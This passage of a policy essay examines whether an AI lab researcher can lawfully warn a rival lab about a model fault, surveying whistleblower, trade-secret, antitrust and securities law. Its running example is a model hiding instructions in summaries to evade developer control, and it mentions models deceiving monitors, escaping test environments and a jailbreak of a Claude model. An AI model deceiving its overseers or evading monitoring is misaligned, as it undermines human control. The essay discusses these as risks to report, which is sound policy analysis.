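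Critics noticed that the signatories had few specific complaints. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The letter's explanation is that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more.

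People who had nothing more to tell could give the same explanation. But Kokotajlo's case makes it more plausible. He had refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, so he was free to criticise the company, and he did so strongly. If a contract made him vague about the details, it must have been his confidentiality agreement. When a researcher sends a vague warning to a rival lab, anyone there who doesn't know the researcher will also doubt whether there is more to tell.

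OpenAI had in effect accepted much of the first principle before the letter appeared, and Anthropic's promises of July and October 2024 also cover most of it. The fourth principle is much more demanding, because it would protect someone who publicly revealed a confidential fault. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that treats unauthorised disclosure as misconduct.

Even a lab that adopted all four principles would not clearly permit the Friday call. The letter lists the board, regulators, an independent organisation and the public as recipients, but not competitors. The signatories accept that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, which is unlikely to finish overnight, and that trade secrets should stay protected until other processes have failed. They wanted to hold companies accountable to outsiders, and a private tip to a rival does not do that. A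 researcher could publish the warning so that the rival sees it, but that would also alert any attacker who could exploit the fault.

### Google DeepMind's paid idle periods

Non-competes, which keep someone from joining a rival, are mainly an issue at Google DeepMind, because much of its staff works in London. British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. California law voids nearly all non-competes for employees, so OpenAI and Anthropic generally cannot use them on their San Francisco staff.

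TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes clauses that have kept DeepMind staff from joining rivals for months after they quit, particularly those who worked on important projects such as Gemini. Some senior researchers must wait a year. DeepMind pays them during this time, an arrangement known as garden leave. One former employee asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start for a year, which is "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, made the complaints public in 2025.

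Google said that its contracts are in line with market standards and that it uses non-competes selectively because the work is sensitive, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. It has a point, since a researcher who moves directly to a rival will still remember recent results. Some employees have considered moving to California to escape the clauses. Others regret missing jobs at start-ups that would not wait for them.

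A researcher in an idle period between labs no longer has current information about the old lab and can't yet search the next one's systems or persuade its managers. If a friend at Google DeepMind calls with a warning for Anthropic, a researcher due to join Anthropic in eight months can do little except suggest someone else to contact. Someone on garden leave may also still legally be an employee, with all the duties of one.

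The clause is meant to let a researcher's technical knowledge go out of date, and it does less damage to their contacts. If Google DeepMind kept growing at its current rate, at least 21 per cent of its research and engineering staff would be new after a year, but most of the researcher's old friends would probably still be there.

The number of people in this position may be growing. According to Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind now adds about two researchers and engineers for every one who leaves, compared with roughly 12 before. Only some of Google DeepMind's staff are in Britain, and the company says it applies non-competes selectively, so outsiders cannot tell how many leavers had to wait. Those who did were probably senior people who had worked on important projects, which would make them the most useful contacts for a warning.

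In 2023 British ministers proposed limiting non-competes to three months, but the proposal did not become law. In November 2025 a new government published a working paper with several options, including a limit on length and an outright ban, and invited comments until February 2026. A three-month limit would halve the shortest idle period that Google DeepMind reportedly uses. The effect might be smaller in practice, because the 2023 proposal would not have limited paid notice periods, and a company could lengthen those to keep people idle.

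### Trade-secret suits

AI companies in California can't use non-competes to keep staff, but they can sue over trade secrets when people leave. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports lawyers saying that companies are turning to these suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees, because engineers are scarce and other kinds of intellectual property protect AI technology poorly. Two disputes involving OpenAI show how this can affect the people involved, though neither is about a safety warning.

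The first began with Xuechen Li, one of about 20 initial engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI sued him in August 2025. The company alleged, according to PPC Land, that he had uploaded confidential data to his own storage three days before resigning to take a job at OpenAI. Li denies wrongdoing. 21CTO's *Why Is xAI Blocking Its Ex‑Engineer From Joining OpenAI?* reports that the following week a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI and gave him three days to surrender his personal devices and cloud accounts. OpenAI says he never worked there.

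In September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain secrets, including source code. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to a summary by its law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), OpenAI argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any secret. It also argued that xAI was relying on "inevitable disclosure", the theory that some people know so much that they cannot work for a rival without using what they know. California does not recognise that theory, which would let a company stop an employee from joining a rival even if the employee had never signed a non-compete.

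The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the suit in February 2026. In her order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI did not point to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI then asked for six months to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin refused because xAI should have investigated before it sued.

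xAI's amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this version for good on 15 June. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that companies routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and that nobody could infer from this that OpenAI had pushed Li to leak anything. Otherwise, she wrote, employers might be liable whenever they asked such a question. This is good news for personal ties, because many of them begin in job interviews, like Nicholas Carlini's long conversations with Anthropic.

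The ruling would help a lab that received the Friday call much less. OpenAI won because xAI could not show that OpenAI had sought secrets from Li or that its engineers knew he might have disclosed any. The colleague who takes the Friday call knows that the caller works for a competitor and is describing an unreleased model. A model's fault may or may not count as a trade secret, but the training details that explain it probably do. The receiving lab's lawyers, if cautious, might prefer that staff hear the one-line hint and refuse the logs.

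Li's position also shows the risk to individuals. When the suit against OpenAI ended after less than nine months, xAI was still pursuing its separate case against him. A large company can treat a lawsuit as a business expense, but an engineer may lose a job before a court decides whether the accusation is true.

The second dispute, between Apple and OpenAI, is about consumer devices and was still going on at the end of November 2026. In July Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, alleging that they had misused its trade secrets. By August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more people had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI and the two men deny the allegations.

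OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's hardware plans through an employee it had rehired after six months at OpenAI, and of trying to frighten others out of leaving. Apple denies using the employee in this way and calls the counterclaims a distraction, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports. OpenAI says 400 people have joined it from Apple. Apple has sued two of them and accused at least 11 others, a little over 3 per cent in total. Any one person is therefore unlikely to be sued or accused, but people thinking of leaving will remember the two defendants' names better than the percentage.

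The searches of people's phones and computers may deter researchers more than the accusations do. OpenAI claims that Apple built its case on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he had left Apple, and that Apple still looks at former employees' personal devices and accounts. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. But in October OpenAI agreed to collect forensic images (complete copies) of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. It also agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues. Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, describes this as voluntary, while Apple says that OpenAI has been ordered to stop.

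If a safety researcher texts a warning to a friend at another company, and either employer is later involved in an unrelated lawsuit, lawyers may copy the phone and find the message. Researchers who know this may prefer to call. A call leaves less evidence of what they disclosed, but the friend then has nothing to show a sceptical manager.

A safety researcher who gives a rival lab a one-sentence warning that helps it avoid an accident is much more likely to be fired than sued, because suing would make the researcher's employer look bad. Sending logs is legally riskier, because a message full of technical evidence would look much like the leaks that xAI and Apple complained about, and the sender would have to explain the difference to a court.

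## Does the law protect a warning sent to a rival lab?

Several laws stop companies from punishing people who report certain dangers or offences, or from using a confidentiality agreement against them. But most of these laws protect a report only when it goes to a listed recipient, such as a regulator or a manager, and the main American and EU whistleblower laws do not list a competitor's employees. British law comes closest to protecting a warning to a rival lab, because in serious cases it does not require a listed recipient.

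| Law | Who has protection | Subject | Recipients | A rival's employee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | Not named |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of a law or regulation | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues who can investigate or correct the violation | No |
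| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual, including contractors | Suspected violations of law | Government officials and attorneys in confidence; courts under seal | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations | Staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; in limited cases the public | Only as a member of the public |
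| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers, including many contractors | Several kinds of wrongdoing, and danger to health or safety | Employer, legal advisers, listed regulators; others under strict conditions | Possibly |

No court appears to have decided whether any of these laws covers a safety warning from one AI lab to another.

### What American law offers the caller

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the only law in the table written for AI developers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model evading its developer's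 control is one way this might happen, so the Friday fault could qualify. But the researcher would need some reason to think that hidden instructions in a model's summaries could lead to harm on that scale.

The person who reads the logs is probably a covered employee, but an interpretability researcher who hears about the fault over lunch may not be. Contractors aren't covered because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

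SB 53 might protect the call, but the argument against is stronger, and a researcher would be unwise to risk a job on it. The law's permitted recipients include "another covered employee" with authority to investigate, discover or correct the reported issue. Read literally, that could include someone at a rival lab, because the definition of a covered employee doesn't require that person to work for the same company and the law calls for liberal interpretation. A safety researcher at Anthropic certainly has authority to investigate Anthropic's models. But the protected report has to concern danger from the caller's own employer, which nobody at a rival can correct. The phrase "another covered employee" also closely follows section 1102.5, where "another employee" most naturally means a colleague.

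SB 53 is fairly generous to employees who report to the right recipient. An employee who sues has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for independent reasons. This helps employees because they rarely have proof of an employer's motives. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, mention a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says her objections had nothing to do with the firing, and she denies the misconduct the company alleged.

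A researcher who reported the Friday fault to the Attorney General and then called a friend at the rival lab would weaken this protection, because their employer could say it dismissed them for the call.

Section 1102.5 covers every employee in California. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) lists who can receive a protected warning: government and law-enforcement agencies, people with authority over the employee, and other employees who can investigate or correct the violation. The section still lets employers enforce rules that protect trade secrets, and it applies only if the researcher has reason to believe that somebody has broken a law or regulation. That may not be true on Friday night, because SB 53 gives a lab 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a lab that has just discovered one has not yet broken the rule by staying silent.

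The Defend Trade Secrets Act has the same limitation. It gives immunity from trade-secret claims but doesn't protect against dismissal. According to the official text on govinfo, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or, "either directly or indirectly", to a government official. A researcher might argue that a friend at another lab was an indirect route to an official, if the friend had agreed to go to a regulator. But the same provision requires the disclosure to be "solely" for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law, and a call intended to make the rival fix its model has another purpose.

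Talking to a lawyer is safer. In 2018 a federal court in Pennsylvania applied the immunity to a dismissed manager whose former employer accused her of giving its trade secrets to her attorney, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*. If the researcher in the Friday case suspects a violation, they could show a lawyer the evidence that night and ask what they may safely tell anyone else. The immunity would not cover the lawyer forwarding the logs to a competitor.

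The SEC's rule is narrower still. It forbids anyone, at private companies as well as listed ones, from impeding a person's contact with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The Friday researcher could use it if the lab had misled investors about the model, but only to report to the SEC.

### Europe's wider exceptions

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It allows staff at the labs' EU offices to report a breach directly to an authority, or directly to the public if the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

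A researcher in Paris might have protection for posting a warning where any attacker could read it, but not for telling only the rival lab that needs it. The researcher could argue that the private warning does less harm and deserves at least as much protection. But the directive defines public disclosure as putting information in the public domain, and a private call does not do that.

EU trade-secret law is more flexible. It has an exception for people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, and the exception doesn't limit whom they can tell. This might defeat a trade-secret claim over the call, although the lab could argue that an unexpected fault in a model is not misconduct. The exception would not necessarily protect the researcher from being fired.

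Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act matters most to Google DeepMind's London staff. Unlike section 1102.5, it can protect a warning about conduct that is legal. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger. The Act also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

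The law protects a worker who warns an organisation about a problem, if the worker reasonably believes that the problem is mainly that organisation's conduct or legal responsibility. It would clearly cover a cleaner who works for a contractor and tells a hospital about a danger on its wards. A researcher at Google DeepMind who thinks that Anthropic's model is dangerous could argue that warning Anthropic is like warning the hospital. Google DeepMind would reply that the researcher had revealed a fault in its own model. The less the researcher says about Google DeepMind's model, the stronger the researcher's argument is.

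Another provision of the Act covers exceptionally serious failures and does not restrict who may receive the information. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, and a tribunal has to pay particular attention to who received it. The researcher could argue that only the rival can search its own logs or stop its own training run. The employer would ask why the researcher had gone to a competitor before trying a manager or a regulator. That objection would be much weaker if the researcher had tried both that evening and reached nobody.

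British courts also expect a disclosure to contain enough facts to point towards a specific problem. "Check your system for X" may be too vague to qualify, even though it reveals the least. A caller in London who wants legal protection should probably also say what the danger is.

Even a strong legal case helps the researcher only afterwards, before a tribunal. The researcher has to decide whether to send the warning without knowing how a judge would rule.

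### Bills in Congress and newer state laws

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more dangers than SB 53. It would protect staff who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not interpreted it to require a catastrophe.

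In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. Congress had not enacted them by late August. In November members were still pressing to add other measures to the bill, including stricter controls on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

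Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers, but Lau and colleagues think it is unclear what the party will do about AI. The previous majority was reluctant to legislate. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Grassley's bill would still not protect the Friday call, because it covers only reports to the government or inside the company. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a bill from October that would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. A competitor is not an obvious recipient under that bill either.

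New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly sets out what developers must publish and report. Staff in New York rely for protection on the state's general whistleblower law, which Sayidali and colleagues single out because it is not limited to violations of law. Illinois's general whistleblower law has also covered substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety since 2025, so staff there need not depend on SB 315, the state's new frontier AI law. Both general laws protect reports to supervisors and public bodies, but neither lists competitors as recipients.

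The state laws seem less likely to be overridden than they did in the summer. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and Republicans in Congress had planned to override state AI laws. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November election upended those plans.

### Telling a regulator instead

A researcher could take the protected route and tell a regulator, hoping it would alert the other labs. The main difficulty is time. If the lab itself decided at nine on Friday evening that it had a reportable incident, it would face the deadlines below.

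| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Saturday, 9 pm |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State | Monday, 9 pm |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Saturday, two weeks later |

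A careful lab would report sooner, and an employee can contact California's Attorney General without waiting for the lab. But the fault may not be reportable. Under SB 53, a lab must report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring only if the model does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The lab could spend several days deciding whether the Friday fault qualifies.

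Once California has the report, SB 53 does not require anyone to warn another lab. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list other developers as recipients. Before sending a report, the two offices must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

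An official who wanted to help could argue that telling a lab to check its models for hidden instructions is different from sending it the report. State lawyers might answer that legislators chose the recipients and left developers out. Nobody seems to have tested the point, and debating it for the first time during an emergency could delay the warning.

From January 2027, the Office must also publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymised and combined information. A rival lab might wait most of a year for the report and then not recognise the fault.

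Federal officials could be more useful as go-betweens. SB 53 allows California to send them a report and puts no explicit limit on what they do with it. But no general federal law requires them to alert other developers, and a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. Officials would probably ask the first lab for permission, which would leave the decision with the people who had not sent the warning. The EU's AI Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets.

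The regulator is the better choice for a danger that will take weeks to develop, because the law protects a researcher who reports to it and the rival's managers are more likely to listen to a government than to an employee's former colleague. The regulator is probably too slow if the danger comes from a training run that finishes in a few days.

### When a conversation between rivals becomes unlawful

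Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rivals to agree not to compete. Exchanging information becomes unlawful when it helps them do this. The usual examples are future prices, output and launch plans, because each company can adjust its own plans to match. In the United States, a plaintiff has to show an agreement that restrains trade. If the complaint is only about an exchange of information, courts normally weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, a test called the rule of reason. EU law is stricter about future plans. A single conversation can break the law, and courts presume that a company takes account of what it hears from a competitor.

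A warning limited to safety would give prosecutors a weak case. A researcher who writes "Our model hides instructions from us, and yours may too" reveals no prices or launch dates and asks for nothing in return. If the rival then stops a training run, it has made its own decision. The warning may also help competition, since customers gain when both companies sell safer products.

The legal position changes if the caller adds, "We'll delay our launch if you delay yours." That is an offer to restrict competition, even if the motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous work. Of the four kinds of warning, warnings about internal plans therefore carry the most risk. A researcher who says the lab will release the model on Tuesday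 anyway is telling a competitor about a launch, although one call from an employee who disagrees with that launch is very unlikely to amount to a cartel.

Company lawyers have had good reason to be cautious since September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

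*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. That supports the distinction between a warning and an agreement. But their complaint uses July's public petition, "Pacing the Frontier", as evidence that coordination had begun months earlier, so a lawyer will worry about how they would present private messages between the people who signed it.

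The government might read those messages too. Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that in October the FTC demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about recent AI security incidents. The investigation concerns consumer protection, but the documents could easily include a message to a rival about an incident.

The companies disagree about whether they need new legal protection. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation. By 15 September, OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google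 on AI Safety* (2026).

An antitrust exemption looks unlikely under the current administration. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Another Law360 article is headlined *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some critics outside government are also skeptical, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

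This dispute is mostly about a coordinated slowdown, which carries far more antitrust risk than a warning. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than people might assume from the debate over a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and several thought courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the rule of reason.

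Many of the experts nevertheless wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a planned activity. Another admitted that leaving the law unchanged might deter useful cooperation, because companies fear legal risk.

Fear of antitrust liability is probably a bigger obstacle than the law itself. A company that loses an antitrust case in the United States can owe three times the damage it caused, while a lawyer who delays a warning until Monday will usually face no penalty. A business review letter could reassure that lawyer, but only if the lab had obtained it well before it needed to send the warning.

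### Warnings about hacking

American law gives warnings between competitors more protection when they concern cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows private organisations to share "cyber threat indicators", such as details of a vulnerability or a way of defeating a security control, with the government and with one another, so a rival lab is clearly a permitted recipient. The Act protects organisations from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and it includes an antitrust exemption.

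The Act would cover a warning that a model had found a way out of a widely used test environment. Whether it covers the Friday case is less clear. Hidden instructions in a summary might count if the model was using them to defeat a security control, but a lab could also see them as ordinary misbehaviour that threatens no computer system. The Act would not cover the release date, because it does not permit companies to exchange information about future competitive planning.

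The Act also does little for a researcher who acts without permission. It mainly protects a lab that has decided to send the warning. Its definition of a private entity includes employees, so the researcher could try to claim the protection personally. But the Act leaves existing contracts in force, and the employer would cite the confidentiality agreement.

Even the lab has to check that the Act is still in force. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026, so protection after that date depends on another renewal. A lapse would not make such warnings illegal. In 2014, before the Act existed, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But during a lapse, a lab's lawyers would be relying on that policy statement instead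 of a statute.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly listed, and Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. A serious fault in an unreleased model could be material information, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A listed company that selectively gives such information to investors or market professionals generally has to make it public. This rule applies mainly to senior officials and staff who deal with investors, so an ordinary safety researcher's call to another lab would usually fall outside it.

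Insider trading is the more realistic problem. Somebody who left Anthropic for OpenAI may still own Anthropic shares. If a friend at Anthropic calls with a warning about the company's new model and the former employee then sells those shares, both could come under investigation. A person who passes on a tip is liable only if they breach a duty for personal benefit. However, American courts count a gift of information to a friend who trades on it as a personal benefit.

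A caller who only wants to prevent an accident has a good precedent in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). A former insurance executive told a financial analyst about a huge fraud, and the analyst's clients sold their shares before the public knew. The Supreme Court cleared the analyst because the executive wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing from the tip. The friend at OpenAI should still avoid trading the shares until the news is public.

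Staff at publicly listed companies have some extra protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids these companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Like the other American whistleblower laws, it does not protect a report to a competitor.

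## Who must approve a disclosure, and can approval be given in advance?

The law seldom protects a private call to a rival lab, so a safety researcher who wants to send a warning and keep their job needs the employer's approval. None of the three labs appears to publish a full list of the people who must agree. In a large company, four kinds of reviewer would typically check a message about an unreleased model. The researcher's manager asks whether the finding is correct. Lawyers look for trade secrets, contract terms and duties to regulators. Security staff consider whether an attacker could use the information, and communications staff consider how the press would report it. If the finding could delay a launch, an executive may also want to decide whether to send the message.

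Whether all the reviewers have to answer matters more than how many there are. Suppose four reviewers would each say yes, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of replying within an hour on a Friday night. If the researcher needs all four, the chance of approval within the hour is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. If the company has decided beforehand that any one of them can approve a warning, the chance is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99 per cent.

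### How the labs review papers and posts

Most public information about approval concerns publications. *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, by Miles Brundage, is one of the few first-hand accounts. Until October 2024, Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and its outputs "reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important.

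Brundage is a believable witness because he helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and still thought it reasonable for a company to have such rules. Meyer (2024) notes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage thanked Sam Altman, among others, for comments on drafts of his farewell post. This may have been a courtesy, but few people show their chief executive a resignation post before publishing it.

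In December 2025, after he had left, another departing researcher accused OpenAI of silencing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Insiders told WIRED that the company had become more cautious about publishing work on the economic harm AI might do. Such work would hardly help a competitor build a better model, so if they are right, reviewers were also protecting OpenAI's reputation. The same reviewers would worry about a warning that an OpenAI model has a serious fault.

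Carlsmith showed Anthropic's communications staff his personal post about joining the company before he published it on 3 November 2025. He was not due to start work until the middle of the month, and he stressed that he spoke only for himself. If he checked a blog post with the company before he had even started, an employee will probably expect to check a message about an unreleased model.

Google DeepMind's review seems to be the slowest. Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to excerpts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). "Strategic" papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work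 that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models.

Google DeepMind also held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. OpenAI would want to know about such weaknesses, but a company can delay a paper and still warn its rival privately. In August 2023, Google DeepMind researchers told OpenAI about a trick that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, and they published it only after OpenAI had fixed the problem.

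A participant in the MATS training programme gathered accounts of disclosure decisions in *On closed-door AI safety research*. The participant was confident that frontier labs keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why, and thought that harmless explanations might be enough, such as a lab having no time to turn an internal note into a paper.

The time it takes to review a paper is a poor guide to how long an urgent warning would take to approve. A lawyer can read a one-sentence warning in a minute, and most managers would hurry if they believed an accident was likely. But companies have a routine for approving papers and may have none for an urgent message to a competitor, which could slow approval. The nearest published figure is the six business days that OpenAI allows for a straightforward report of model misbehaviour, and it applies to telling the public.

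The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an incident response led by the affected company's technical, legal and security teams, which may call on outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors, government agencies and industry bodies. The list omits rival developers, although their systems may have the same fault. The Forum advises companies to write response plans, test how staff escalate a problem and get to know outside partners before an incident, because organisations that prepare this way respond better than those that start under pressure.

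### Who knows enough to warn

A researcher can ask for sign-off only if they know about the danger. Labs increasingly compartmentalise information, limiting each employee to what their job requires. OpenAI calls its version "information tenting". Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that in 2024, while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI has since refined the system.

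OpenAI also extended its controls. By July 2025, The Decoder reported, employees could open only the projects they had clearance for, some doors required biometric checks, and internal systems stayed offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. Even senior staff could not see into one another's projects, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Less is public about compartmentalisation at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

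These walls greatly reduce how many friendships could carry a warning. Suppose that 25 safety researchers at one lab each have a friend at another, and that one in five people at each lab has clearance for the relevant project. Only about five of the 25 are likely to know of the danger. If the friend also needs clearance to understand the warning and act on it, only about one pair remains.

A friend without clearance can still pass the message to a manager, so the second reduction may be less severe. But the friend may not know that the project exists, let alone who runs it, and colleagues with clearance may refuse to discuss it. The caller will know even less than the friend. OpenAI reportedly closed its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 but, according to The Next Web, did not publicly name Saachi Jain as the executive responsible for catastrophic risks until 18 August. For more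 than two weeks, an outsider with a warning about one of those risks could not have looked up the right person.

### Why companies want these controls

Companies mainly defend compartmentalisation as a protection against theft. OpenAI sped up its security programme after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek used distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Compartmentalisation does little to prevent distillation, because anyone can collect outputs from a public product without knowing an OpenAI employee. It does protect training methods and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which would be worth far more to a thief.

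False or exaggerated alarms are another reason to control disclosures, and a case from June 2026 shows how disruptive they can be. Amazon researchers found prompts that got around some of the safety restrictions on Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with US officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sherwood News. The government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including some of its own staff. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and its restricted sister model for everyone.

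Anthropic said that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, and that the same technique might work on other companies' models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in downplaying the problem, and the officials may have known more than they told the company. But if its account is right, a one-line warning was enough to take a major product offline worldwide. The case also weakens the argument that executive approval makes warnings careful, because a chief executive took this one to the government.

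Companies also worry that attackers will learn from a warning how to exploit a flaw. The Forum plans to withhold some of its safety tools from the public for this reason. The danger grows with the number of people who receive the information, so it is a stronger reason to avoid publishing a warning than to avoid phoning one person at a rival lab.

Lawyers also consider the risk of liability. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so could expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a duty to report to a regulator. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June that companies need clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Export controls are easy to forget in an informal conversation. Sending controlled technical data from San Francisco to a colleague in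 London can count as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign national in the same office.

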